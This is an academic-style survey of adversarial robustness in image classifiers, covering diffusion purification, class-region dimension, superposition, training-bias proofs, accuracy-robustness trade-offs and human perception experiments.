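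Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that the purifier moved CIFAR-10 images farther from the unperturbed originals on average, rather than simply undoing the perturbation. The average L2 distance from the original rose from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 after it. The purified images also looked less like the originals by a standard measure of visual similarity. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) similarly finds that purification mostly smooths perturbations and rarely restores the original response.

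Most of that movement is random. When Liu and Wei kept the random numbers fixed, a cluster of slightly different images shrank from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24, whereas fresh random numbers spread copies of a single image out to 3.28. The shrinking does increase robustness, and purifiers that shrank the cluster more gained more robustness. The shrinking mainly affects perturbations that leave the manifold and largely preserves those along it, as the manifold view would suggest. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* concludes that these purifiers cannot remove perturbations, which is hard to reconcile with Liu and Wei's measurements.

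Evaluation has since become stricter. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses 200 PGD steps, each averaged over 20 random runs, because AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion purifiers. *TARO* (2026) tests these purifiers against DiffBreak, an attack that makes smooth changes closer to natural variation. DiffBreak reduced two standard diffusion purifiers to 0.0% accuracy, while TARO's own purifier kept much higher accuracy. These figures can't be compared with those at 8/255, because DiffBreak limits how different the image looks rather than the size of the change in any norm.

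The prediction that returning images to the manifold restores accuracy has therefore failed for the learned manifolds that researchers have properly attacked. Purification by a model trained only on natural images helps somewhat, since a standard classifier alone would score about 0% under attack. Supporters can reply that a perfect model of natural images would do better. On the artificial letters, where Stutz and colleagues knew the manifold, projection recovered the original image, but they gave the program the correct letter and font, which a real purifier would have to infer.

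### Measuring the dimension of class regions

Salvatore and colleagues sample a class region by starting from random pixels and adjusting them along the gradient of the network's confidence in that class until it exceeds 90%. They collect up to a million samples.

They use two measures of dimension. The participation ratio comes from the variances λ of the samples along their principal directions:

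(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)

If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the first measure equals k. The second measure compares the distances from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. On a d-dimensional surface, the second distance is more than μ times the first for a share μ⁻ᵈ of the samples, so in high dimensions the two distances are almost equal. This method underestimates high dimensions unless the number of samples is exponential in the dimension, so the large values are lower bounds.

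| Inputs | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | About 10 | About 20 |
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | About 3,060 of 3,072 | At least 500 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | About 250 | At least 150 |
| CLIP, small images, "a photo of a cat" | 2,650 of 3,072 | At least 412 |
| Photographs of rooms and buildings | About 20 | About 45 |
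| CLIP, full-size images | Over 135,000 of 150,528 | At least 3,450 |

CLIP has no fixed classes, so Salvatore and colleagues searched for images whose match with a text description scored at least 0.6. The excess dimension was as large as for ordinary classifiers, which shows that the excess does not depend on training with class labels. The set of images matching a string of random letters had about the same dimension as the set matching "a photo of a bedroom", and samples from both sets looked like noise.

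In their ellipsoid model, the average squared distance from a random point to a d-dimensional class region in a D-dimensional cube is roughly

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. The first term is the distance in the directions the ellipsoid lacks, and the second is how far the point lies beyond its edge in the directions it has. When d and D are both 3,072, the formula gives only about 11, compared with about 50 in the simulations, because it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere.

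Even that model does not produce adversarial examples of the usual size. A squared distance of 50 is an L2 distance of about 7, while a perturbation of 8/255 has an L2 length of at most 1.74. A region can also have high dimension without being close to a random point. A ball of radius 1 has all 3,072 dimensions, but by the formula its average squared distance from a random point is still about 470.

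Salvatore and colleagues predicted that dimension would be linked to robust accuracy and that lower-dimensional regions would be further from random points. Both correlations appeared across the 18 CIFAR-10 networks and again across ImageNet networks. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, the regions for deer, dogs and horses had participation ratios of only 80 to 140, and samples from them were recognisable as those animals. Salvatore and colleagues attributed the continued vulnerability of even the best networks to the remaining gap between about 250 dimensions and 10.

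### Whether excess dimension causes fragility

Samples from a fragile network stay close to their random starting points, which inflates the measured dimension and shrinks the measured distance. The two predictions are therefore less independent than they look. A million images of random pixels would have a participation ratio of about 3,060, the same as the standard network's.

Strictly speaking, every network's region has all 3,072 dimensions, because a network that is 91% confident about an image will stay above 90% after any small enough change to any pixel. The measured dimension therefore describes how widely the samples spread, which depends on where the search began and the gradients it followed. Salvatore and colleagues found that distances from real photographs were strongly correlated with distances from noise, but they reported this only for the "truck" region.

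The fixed threshold makes the comparison harder to interpret. Standard networks are usually more than 95% confident about photographs they classify correctly, but robust ones are only 60% to 70% confident. A 90% threshold is therefore far above a robust network's confidence for most photographs of real cats, and the search has to change the pixels more to reach it. For CLIP, the threshold of 0.6 is twice the score of a typical matching photograph. Setting the threshold at each network's usual confidence would make the comparison fairer.

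Even if the correlation holds, a network can be robust without a large fall in dimension. One network with 43% robust accuracy had participation ratios from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. Adversarial training could also lower dimension and raise robustness without one causing the other. Salvatore and colleagues argue that the features account cannot explain why whole regions shrink, but a network that ignores faint patterns would need larger changes before it became confident, which would produce the same trend. Because the rival accounts also predict this trend, it doesn't help decide which of them is right.

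The dimension of photographs may also be a poor substitute for the dimension of human perception. People recognise cats in sketches, in cartoons and under heavy noise, none of which are in CIFAR-10. A person would still see a cat after a faint change to any combination of pixels, so the set of images people call cats also extends a little way in every direction. Nobody can sample that set by following a person's gradients, so the figures of 10 and 3,060 come from different procedures.

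A sharper test would compare classes within a single network, which keeps the training method the same. If the account is right, attackers should find it easier to push images into the network's high-dimensional classes than into its low-dimensional ones. In the network with 43% robust accuracy, for example, it should be easier to get a photograph of a truck classified as a frog than as a dog.

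## The view that training packs features together or picks fragile solutions

Measurements of class regions describe fragile networks but don't explain how training produces them. There are two main accounts of how this happens. According to the superposition account, networks store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap, and attackers exploit that overlap. According to the training-bias account, gradient descent settles on fragile networks even when a robust network with the same design is possible.

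### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a network has to store the strengths of three features, x₁, x₂ and x₃, in a hidden layer with only two dimensions. It can give each feature a direction of length 1 and space the directions 120 degrees apart. The cosine of 120 degrees is −1/2, so when the network reads feature 1 back by projecting onto its direction, it gets

x₁ − x₂/2 − x₃/2

A change of 1 in any feature registers as −1/2 on each of the others, an effect called interference.

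Interference does no harm when features appear one at a time. If x₁ is 1 and the others are 0, the three readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and a ReLU turns the negative ones into zero. If x₁ and x₂ are both 1, the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so both features come out at half their true strength. Packing features together therefore helps when each feature is absent from most inputs.

An attacker can combine features in ways that natural inputs rarely do. If each strength may change by ε, raising x₁ and lowering the other two moves the first reading by 2ε instead of ε. The effect grows as more features are packed into the same number of dimensions. When n features are spread evenly over m dimensions, the worst change of a given L2 length moves a reading by √(n/m) times that length. For 100 features in 20 dimensions, this factor is 2.2. Under an L-infinity limit it is about 20, because many small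 overlaps add up, much as in the linear view.

### Superposition and robustness in small networks

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress lists of random feature strengths and then reconstruct them. As they made the features sparser, the networks packed in more features per dimension. The researchers attacked the networks with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. They calculated these from the weights because gradient attacks had struggled on very sparse inputs, where the ReLU units were nearly always off. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

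They pointed out that unlimited data might not remove this weakness, because packing features together is the best way to reconstruct sparse inputs. This distinguishes the superposition explanation from one based on a shortage of data, and it fits the failure of standard training to produce robust models even on very large datasets.

Elhage and colleagues were "hesitant to speculate" about how much superposition matters in practice. They did say that if it were the main cause, one could expect adversarial examples to exist and robust networks to be less accurate but easier to interpret. Researchers had already observed all of this, so it counts only as accommodation. They went further in suggesting that adversarial examples would transfer between networks if correlations between features determined how the networks arranged those features, which implies that transfer should fail when nothing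 fixes the arrangement.

Gorton and Lewis repeated the sparsity experiment in 2025 with 100 features, 20 hidden dimensions and a gradient attack that starts from a little random noise. Across 30 networks, vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip where the networks arranged their features in opposite pairs. The comparison is complicated because changing the sparsity also changes the data. They argue that this should weaken the trend they found, since an attack has fewer active units to exploit when fewer features are present.

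They also tested whether robustness affects superposition, by training the networks on an equal mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these networks stored fewer features per dimension, and in the pair they compared closely, the robust network had about half as much average interference. The networks trained this way were often more robust than their level of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number. Gorton and Lewis believed they were the first to show that robustness affects superposition, but Elhage and colleagues had briefly reported the same effect. In that earlier experiment, superposition disappeared completely only when the training attacks were 80% as long as the inputs.

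### The one-way test in ResNet18

In image classifiers, Gorton and Lewis could vary robustness but not superposition. They also could not measure superposition directly, because nobody can list the true features of a photograph. They took ResNet18 networks that others had trained on ImageNet against L2 attacks of different sizes, and fitted sparse autoencoders to the networks' hidden layers. A sparse autoencoder approximately reconstructs a layer's activity from a few features in a large dictionary. Gorton and Lewis expected its errors to be larger when the layer held more features in superposition.

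At every sparsity level tested, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks more accurately. The superposition account predicts this, but so does the features account, because a network that drops its fragile features has fewer to store.

A further test counted the dictionary features that each image activated. In the last stage of the network, ordinary images activated 126 on average, images altered by one-step FGSM 128, and images altered by PGD 351. The increase under PGD is what one would expect if attacks work through interference. But FGSM also fools standard networks and barely changed the count, so a large increase does not seem necessary for an attack to succeed.

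### Predicting transfer and side effects

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* uses a task in which the correct answer is always known. Each input has k groups of numbers, one group per class, and the correct class is the group with the largest sum. The network compresses the input to m dimensions before it scores the classes. A perturbed input counts as adversarial only if the network's answer changes while the group with the largest sum stays the same.

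The best L2 attack on such a network changes input number i in proportion to

vᵢ · (w_target − w_source)

where vᵢ is the direction in which the network stores that number and each w is the direction from which it reads a class's score. Suppose four classes share two dimensions and point north, east, south and west. To turn an east input into a north one, the attacker lowers the numbers for east and raises those for north. The attacker also raises the numbers for west, which count against east, and lowers those for south, which count against north. A person who knew only the task would see no reason to touch west or south.

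PGD found almost exactly the perturbations the formula predicts, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. The match is weak evidence for superposition because the formula is the gradient of a linear network, and PGD follows gradients whether or not features overlap.

The robustness results are more informative. When m equalled k, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With a two-dimensional bottleneck, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. Having more classes also makes the task harder, but with a five-dimensional bottleneck, robust accuracy was still 87.2% for ten classes.

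The study also tested the 2022 suggestion about transfer, using seven classes in two dimensions. When the input numbers were independent, separately trained networks arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Linking the classes in pairs raised this to 33%. When the correlations fixed the order of all seven classes around a circle, 98% transferred. An earlier version of the experiment gave 18%, 32% and 94%. This confirms the prediction for small networks. If attacks transferred simply because networks learn the same useful patterns from the same kind of data, the rate should not have been so low when the input numbers were independent.

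For image classifiers, the study predicted which other classes' scores an attack would change. In one example, a perturbation that made a vision transformer label a truck as a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". The study based its predictions on the overlaps between the class directions in the network's last layer. It excluded the source and target classes because an attack changes their scores by design. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, at different bottleneck widths.

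| Bottleneck width | Average overlap between class directions | Correlation of predicted and actual side effects | Accuracy, unperturbed | Robust accuracy at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

As predicted, the side effects followed the overlaps closely in narrow bottlenecks and only loosely in wide ones. This is partly arithmetic, since a network that computes ten scores from two numbers can't change one score without changing others. Networks trained from different random starts also arranged the classes in similar ways, such as placing cats near dogs, which is expected on any account in which networks confuse similar-looking classes.

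The last column of the table matters most for the theory, and its results are unfavourable. Widening the bottleneck from 2 to 10 removed most of the overlap but barely changed robust accuracy. Of the images each network classified correctly before the attack, the share it still classified correctly afterwards fell from 20% to 15%. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference* presents the nearly constant robust accuracy as evidence that fragility does not come from a general lack of capacity, because accuracy on blurred and noisy images rose with width. But removing the overlap did not remove the adversarial examples here, as it had in the small networks.

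The prediction that less superposition means more robustness therefore failed for the class directions in the last layer. It remains untested for the many unlabelled features in earlier layers, which the bottleneck does not control. The study concludes that superposition "suffices" for vulnerability and that its experiments do not show it to be necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the input, so superposition may matter most in networks that have few dimensions relative to the number of features they represent.

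### Proofs that training reaches fragile networks

In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) studied two-class classification by ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Their training examples have d coordinates and length √d, and any two are nearly at right angles. A robust network for such data is easy to construct. Each hidden unit responds to one example and has a threshold high enough that its output is zero near all the others. Changing the network's predicted class for any training example takes a perturbation of length proportional to √d, and no classifier can do better by more than a constant factor.

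With the usual logistic loss and very small steps, once gradient descent classifies every example correctly, it is known to move towards weights that satisfy the first-order conditions for the problem of finding the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Vardi and colleagues proved that every network satisfying those conditions is fragile on the data they studied.

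They gave an example of why small weights can be a bad sign. Each training example has a single non-zero coordinate, with one example per coordinate and half of the examples in each class. Giving the units high thresholds makes the network robust but requires larger weights. Setting the thresholds to zero allows smaller weights, but then every unit is exactly at its switching point for every example except its own. A slight push towards all the examples of the opposite class switches on half of the units together. In 10,000 dimensions, the robust network withstands any perturbation shorter than 50, while a perturbation of length 2.8 fools the network with zero thresholds.

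In the general theorem, the attacker creates a perturbation by adding up the training examples of one class, subtracting those of the other, and scaling the result. Apart from its sign, this perturbation works unchanged on every training example and on every network of this kind that training might reach. That would explain why some perturbations fool a network on many images at once and why they transfer between networks, but it is accommodation rather than prediction, because researchers already knew both facts.

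The theorem covers robustness only on the training examples, and it allows at most roughly d of them if they are exactly at right angles to each other, or roughly √d if they are random. An extension allows larger datasets if the examples closest to the decision boundary meet the same conditions. In experiments with up to 1,000 dimensions, Vardi and colleagues used as many as d^1.5 examples, and small perturbations still changed the networks' answers for almost all of them. But they had labelled those examples at random, so the networks could only memorise them, and memorisation can cause fragility by itself, as in Nakkiran's experiment with wrong labels.

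### Feature averaging and finer labels

In 2023, Frei and colleagues extended the argument to clustered data, where a network can generalize to new examples. According to *Feature Averaging*, they proved that training produces networks that are almost perfectly accurate but much less robust than the best available network. Min and Vidal then conjectured what these networks look like, and *Feature Averaging* proves a version of their conjecture.

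The data consist of k clusters, split roughly evenly between two classes, with Gaussian noise around each cluster's centre. The centres have length √d and are at right angles to one another. A robust network would give each cluster its own unit. Gradient descent instead gives every unit for a class nearly the same weights, proportional to the average of that class's cluster centres.

The average is enough to classify ordinary inputs, but an input from one cluster matches only one part of it. An attacker can shift the input slightly away from every centre of its own class and towards every centre of the other. This takes a perturbation of length about √(d/k), whereas a robust network would withstand one proportional to √d. With 10 clusters in 3,072 dimensions, the perturbation has a length of about 18, and the centres are 78 apart. Because the perturbation is more than a fifth of that distance,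 explaining changes too faint to see would require many more clusters than the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

The proof requires the number of dimensions, d, to be at least of the order of k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters. For ten clusters, that is about 10 billion dimensions. The proof also requires small initial weights and a fixed output layer. Simulations in 3,072 dimensions showed the same averaging, so the effect doesn't depend on having billions of dimensions.

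The account predicts that standard training should produce more robust networks if the labels name the individual clusters. *Feature Averaging* proves this for the data it studies. A network trained to tell all k clusters apart learns them separately, and it withstands perturbations of size proportional to √d when its answers are then grouped into the two original classes. This result depends on gradient descent as well as the finer labels, because a fragile network could also name every cluster correctly, but gradient descent does not produce one.

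To test the remedy on images, the researchers divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and the MNIST digits into odd and even. They trained one ResNet18 on the two group labels and another on all ten labels, then scored both on the two-group task. On both datasets, the network trained on ten labels was more robust to L2 PGD attacks. This confirms the direction of the prediction, though stronger attacks might narrow the gap. The result also fits the data account, since ten labels give a network more information about each image than two do.

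A companion experiment found averaged weights in networks trained on two labels and separate weights in those trained on ten. It retrained only the last two layers of a network that had already learned all ten CIFAR-10 classes, so it shows how those layers combine features that are already separate, but not whether training merges features in earlier layers.

The usual class labels are clearly not detailed enough to make networks robust on photographs, since standard training on CIFAR-10's ten classes or ImageNet's thousand still produces fragile networks. Supporters can reply that the important features are parts of objects, such as ears and wheels, which class labels do not identify. *Feature Averaging* cites two studies in which marking the parts of objects in the training images made classifiers substantially more robust. It also conjectures that deep networks combine many robust local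 features into one fragile feature, which would link this account to the non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues.

### Where the two accounts disagree

The accounts differ most clearly in what they predict for wide networks. If features overlap only because dimensions are scarce, a wide enough network should store them separately and become more robust under standard training. The theorem of Vardi and colleagues applies at any width, so on the training-bias account extra units should not help. This prediction is compatible with the law of robustness, which sets a minimum size for a robust network without implying that training will find one.

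Two experiments come close to testing this. Vardi and colleagues varied the width of their networks from 100 to 8,000 units, with as many random training examples as input dimensions. The perturbation needed to change the networks' answers stayed almost the same, even though the widest networks had at least eight units for every example. The vision transformers also stayed fragile when their bottleneck was as wide as the number of classes. Both results favour the training-bias account, but neither is decisive. The wide networks had memorised random labels, and nobody measured how much their features overlapped. In the transformers, features may still have overlapped in the layers before the bottleneck.

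Width alone may not distinguish the two accounts, because training can pack features together even when there is room. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference* also reports that, in transformers with 384 dimensions and no bottleneck, stronger weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights) reduced the number of dimensions effectively used from 29 to 6. The correlation between predicted and actual side effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79. If training causes the crowding, both accounts predict that wide networks will be fragile. A direct test would keep a wide network's features at right angles during training. If overlap is the cause, the adversarial examples should disappear, but the zero-threshold network of Vardi and colleagues is fragile even though it stores its features at right angles.

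Finer labels could also help separate the accounts. If superposition causes fragility, finer labels should make a narrow network less robust, because they add features that have to share the same few dimensions. On the averaging account, they should make it more robust. The existing results do not conflict, because the ResNet18 networks had far more than ten dimensions, and the small networks that became fragile as classes were added also had a harder task. Training a network with a two- or three-dimensional bottleneck on ten labels and scoring it on two groups would test the two predictions against each other.

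## Whether a classifier can be both accurate and robust

The explanations differ on what the best possible classifier could achieve. On the strong geometric view, a classifier that makes even a few ordinary errors is fragile almost everywhere, so no realistic classifier is both accurate and robust. If the cause is too little data, too small a network or a bias in training, a classifier can be both, but current methods fail to find it. The features account falls in between, because fragile patterns help to predict labels and a network that ignores them should therefore lose some accuracy.

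### One strong feature and many weak ones

By 2018 several groups had noticed that adversarial training lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argued that this cost might remain even with unlimited data. In their example, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has d + 1 numbers:

x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

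x₂, …, x_{d+1} = ηy + Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1

When p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03, the first number is a strong feature. It gives the right label 95% of the time, and small changes can't reverse its sign. Each of the other numbers is almost useless alone, but their average has a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time.

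An attacker who may change each number by 2η, or 0.06, can move every weak feature from its own class's mean to the other class's mean. Averaging the weak features then gives the wrong class 99.9% of the time.

No other classifier avoids the problem. On some inputs, the strong feature points to one class and the weak features point to the other. Without an attack, about 5% of inputs are like this, and the weak features are almost always right. Under attack, about 95% are like this, and the strong feature is right. The two cases look the same, so a classifier can't get both right. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with ordinary accuracy 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most pδ/(1 − p), which is 19δ here. An ordinary accuracy of 99% therefore limits robust accuracy to 19%, and 96% limits it to 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without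 an attack.

More data does not help, because the most accurate classifier is fragile. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, if the weak features are slightly stronger, a linear SVM trained on unlimited data has over 99% accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives it accuracy p on both measures. Their model fits real networks better than the two-Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, in which plain averaging becomes robust given enough examples.

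Tsipras and colleagues also varied the number of training images. With few images, adversarial training raised ordinary accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. As they added images, the gain shrank and then became a loss. If a shortage of data caused the loss, more images should have reduced it. But they had no more images than the full datasets contained, and Carmon and colleagues later raised a robust network's ordinary accuracy by adding training images from outside CIFAR-10. The loss of accuracy was already known, so the features account explained it only after the fact.

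### How far apart the classes lie

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, asked whether images of different classes are close enough for an attacker to confuse them. They measured the L-infinity distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Twice the budget (2ε) | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image |
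|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| SVHN | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

An attacker can make two images identical only if they are at most 2ε apart. In all four datasets, the closest pair is further apart than that once a handful of duplicated or very noisy images are removed from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet.

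With classes this far apart, labelling every input by the nearest class is robust. Yang and colleagues proved that the scores behind such a classifier can also be smooth. Suppose the classes are at least 2r apart, and each class's score is its distance from the input divided by r. The classifier picks the class with the lowest score. An image has a score of 0 for its own class and at least 2 for every other. Moving it by less than r changes each score by less than 1, so its own class still has the lowest score. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is "not intrinsic".

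Yang and colleagues' measurements don't support such a strong conclusion, because data from an example for which Tsipras and colleagues proved the trade-off would pass the same test. In a sample of 50,000 inputs with 10,000 weak features each, even the closest pair from opposite classes would differ by more than 4 in some coordinate, about 70 times the attacker's budget of 0.06. Yang and colleagues point out that the distribution in this example is not separated, since Gaussian noise can take any value, but they had only samples of photographs, which can't show whether the distribution of photographs is separated.

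L-infinity distance also makes it easy for classes to count as well separated. It depends only on the colour value that differs most, and two different photographs nearly always differ a lot in at least one value. Shuffling the labels of CIFAR-10 would probably leave most of its classes about as well separated as before, although nobody could then learn the task.

The measurements show that the benchmark images themselves don't force a trade-off, because some function classifies all of them correctly under every change of up to 8/255. They don't show whether anyone can learn a function that does this for new images. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) illustrates the problem with two groups of points in a plane. Many straight lines separate the groups, but if the gap is only just wide enough for the largest change the attacker can make,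 only one of them is robust. A learner can find that line only after seeing points at the edges of the gap. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also says that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data.

Yang and colleagues' results also show that at least part of the accuracy lost in adversarial training comes from poor generalisation, which a better method or more data can reduce. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.84% of unperturbed training images correctly but only 83.51% of test images, compared with 93.81% of test images for a standard network. They then added dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting. On SVHN, this raised one robust network's ordinary accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and its accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack from 54.37%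 to 62.41%. The best standard network had an ordinary accuracy of 96.66%. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, adversarial training lowered the ordinary accuracy of the larger of their two networks by only 0.03 points, and two related methods did not lower it at all.

### The accuracy cost up to 2026

*VanillaBench* compares robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard with standard models of the same design. The table gives the average loss of ordinary accuracy where there was an exact match, and the most robust model's results under AutoAttack.

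| Dataset and budget | Average loss of accuracy | Most robust model: ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 4.0 points | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 7.9 points | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 14.0 points | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 8.5 points | 78.8% | 62.1% |

CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, each with a tenth as many training images as a CIFAR-10 class. The larger loss on CIFAR-100 could come from having fewer examples per class or from finer distinctions that depend on fragile details, so it favours neither the data account nor the features account. Including approximate matches raises the CIFAR-100 figure to 17.5 points, but *VanillaBench* seems to have used a CIFAR-10 baseline for the leading model, so the exact matches are more reliable.

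The loss of ordinary accuracy from making a classifier robust has shrunk over time. Robust CIFAR-10 models published in 2018 averaged 87.1% ordinary accuracy, and those published in 2024, the leaderboard's most recent year, averaged 91.4%. On ImageNet the average rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reported a loss of about 10 points for its ImageNet networks.

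Robust accuracy rose over the same period, so the gains in ordinary accuracy didn't come from giving up robustness. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had about 87% ordinary and 44% robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 network has 93.68% and 73.71%. (The 75.3% in the table belongs to a modified network of the same design. RobustBench still ranked the original first in June 2026, probably because a stronger attack lowers the modified network's figure.) Standard wide residual networks reach about 96% ordinary accuracy, so the apparent loss of ordinary accuracy in the leading robust networks has shrunk from about 9 points to between 2 and 3.

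The true loss of accuracy is probably somewhat larger, because Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 500 million generated images, and a standard network might also improve with that much data. No one has published the accuracy of a standard network of exactly their design. The best standard CIFAR-10 classifier of any design reaches 99.5%.

Work from 2026 further reduces the trade-off between accuracy and robustness but does not eliminate it. *Robust Alignment* (2026) modifies two existing forms of adversarial training and raises both ordinary and robust accuracy on three datasets of small images. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) finds that adversarial fine-tuning still severely reduces the accuracy of image-text models such as CLIP. The paper introduces a method that avoids much of this loss, but describes combining robustness with accuracy as an open problem.

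### Attacks on human vision

People recognise objects accurately, and the usual perturbations don't seem to affect them, which suggests that a system can be both accurate and robust. But researchers can't compute gradients through a brain, so they have to make the images by attacking neural networks and then show them to people. They can therefore miss images that would fool people.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) changed photographs by up to 32 of 255 brightness steps to fool ten networks at once. They gave each network an extra layer that imitates the eye's blurring. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by flickering patterns, and chose between two classes such as cat and dog. As a control, the researchers turned some perturbations upside down before adding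 them, which removed almost all of their effect on networks.

Of the 35 people who saw cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the perturbed pictures than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate than on the upside-down controls. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports the same experiment and estimates that the attack raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the control. In another condition, people saw a picture of something else, such as an airplane, and had to call it a cat or a dog. They chose the attacker's class more often than chance, so the perturbations did more than make the pictures harder to see.

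The attack still has some effect when people can look for as long as they like. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the test with pictures of cats and dogs and no time limit, and people made errors on 13.5% of the attacked pictures and 8.9% of the controls. They say the perturbations may simply have covered useful details. Elsayed and colleagues judged that their own pictures did not generally fool people without a time limit. They suggested that feedback connections in the brain might make people more robust, or that attacks on networks without feedback might not carry over to a brain that uses it.

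In their main experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues used smaller changes, of 2 to 16 steps, and set no time limit. People saw two versions of one photograph, perturbed towards different classes, and chose the one that looked more like a given class, such as a cat. With changes of 2 steps, they picked the version perturbed towards that class 52% of the time, a small bias but too consistent across several hundred people to be chance. A network that was not used to make the perturbations picked that version 85.3% of the time.

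The result gives the features account some support, because perturbations that exploited only the quirks of particular networks should have left people at 50%. It is weak evidence about human robust accuracy. People rarely misclassified a single perturbed picture even at 16 steps, so they can respond to a faint pattern without changing their answer.

An earlier dispute concerned much stranger images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people could often predict the labels that networks gave to adversarial images, including some that looked like television static. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) found that agreement between people and networks fell to near chance once they controlled the choice of images and possible answers. Veerabadran and colleagues also used forced choices, which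 raises a similar worry, but their controls address much of it because people shown the same pair of images chose differently when the question changed.

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reported much larger effects on people from perturbations made by attacking adversarially trained networks. The 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal. With perturbations made on a robust network and an L2 budget of 30, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. When the attack aimed at a particular animal, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same size made on a standard network had almost no effect. Longer viewing times, up to 800 milliseconds, made little difference.

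This budget is large. Spread evenly, it changes each colour value by about 20 steps, and it is about five times the largest L2 change allowed under the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255. But it is less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, which is about 130, and random changes of this size do not disrupt people's answers. People needed perturbations about twice as large as robust networks did for the same disruption. So people also make errors near ordinary photographs, if these answers count as errors. But if an attack has drawn something birdlike into a picture of a dog, a viewer who reports a bird may be describing the new picture correctly.

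### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

Robust accuracy assumes that no change within the allowed size alters what a picture shows. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) produced small changes that altered the class according to human labellers. Networks with proven robustness kept the old label. A network can therefore be too robust, and defences against ordinary attacks made this kind of error more common.

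Bartoldson and colleagues looked for such images in the CIFAR-10 benchmark. AutoAttack had found changes that fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of these images, and the three people then labelled the clean versions. Assuming the other 7,371 attacked images would be labelled correctly, the people's average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46% and GPT-4's would be 85.31%.

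An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four labellers, or one with high confidence, gave the original label. The other 727 counted as invalid. In 39% of these, most labellers made the same mistake as the network, often because the picture clearly showed another class. The rest showed nothing recognisable as the labelled object. Removing all 727 raises robust accuracy to 79.49% for the network and an estimated 96.46% for people.

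The 90% figure is a rough guide to the human ceiling. Only three people took part, all from the research team. They mislabelled more than a tenth of the clean versions, which accounts for roughly 3 or 4 of the 10 points they lost, so the ceiling could be higher. It could also be lower, because the attack was aimed at the network. An attack aimed at people might find more pictures that they would mislabel, and attacks on other robust networks might spoil other images.

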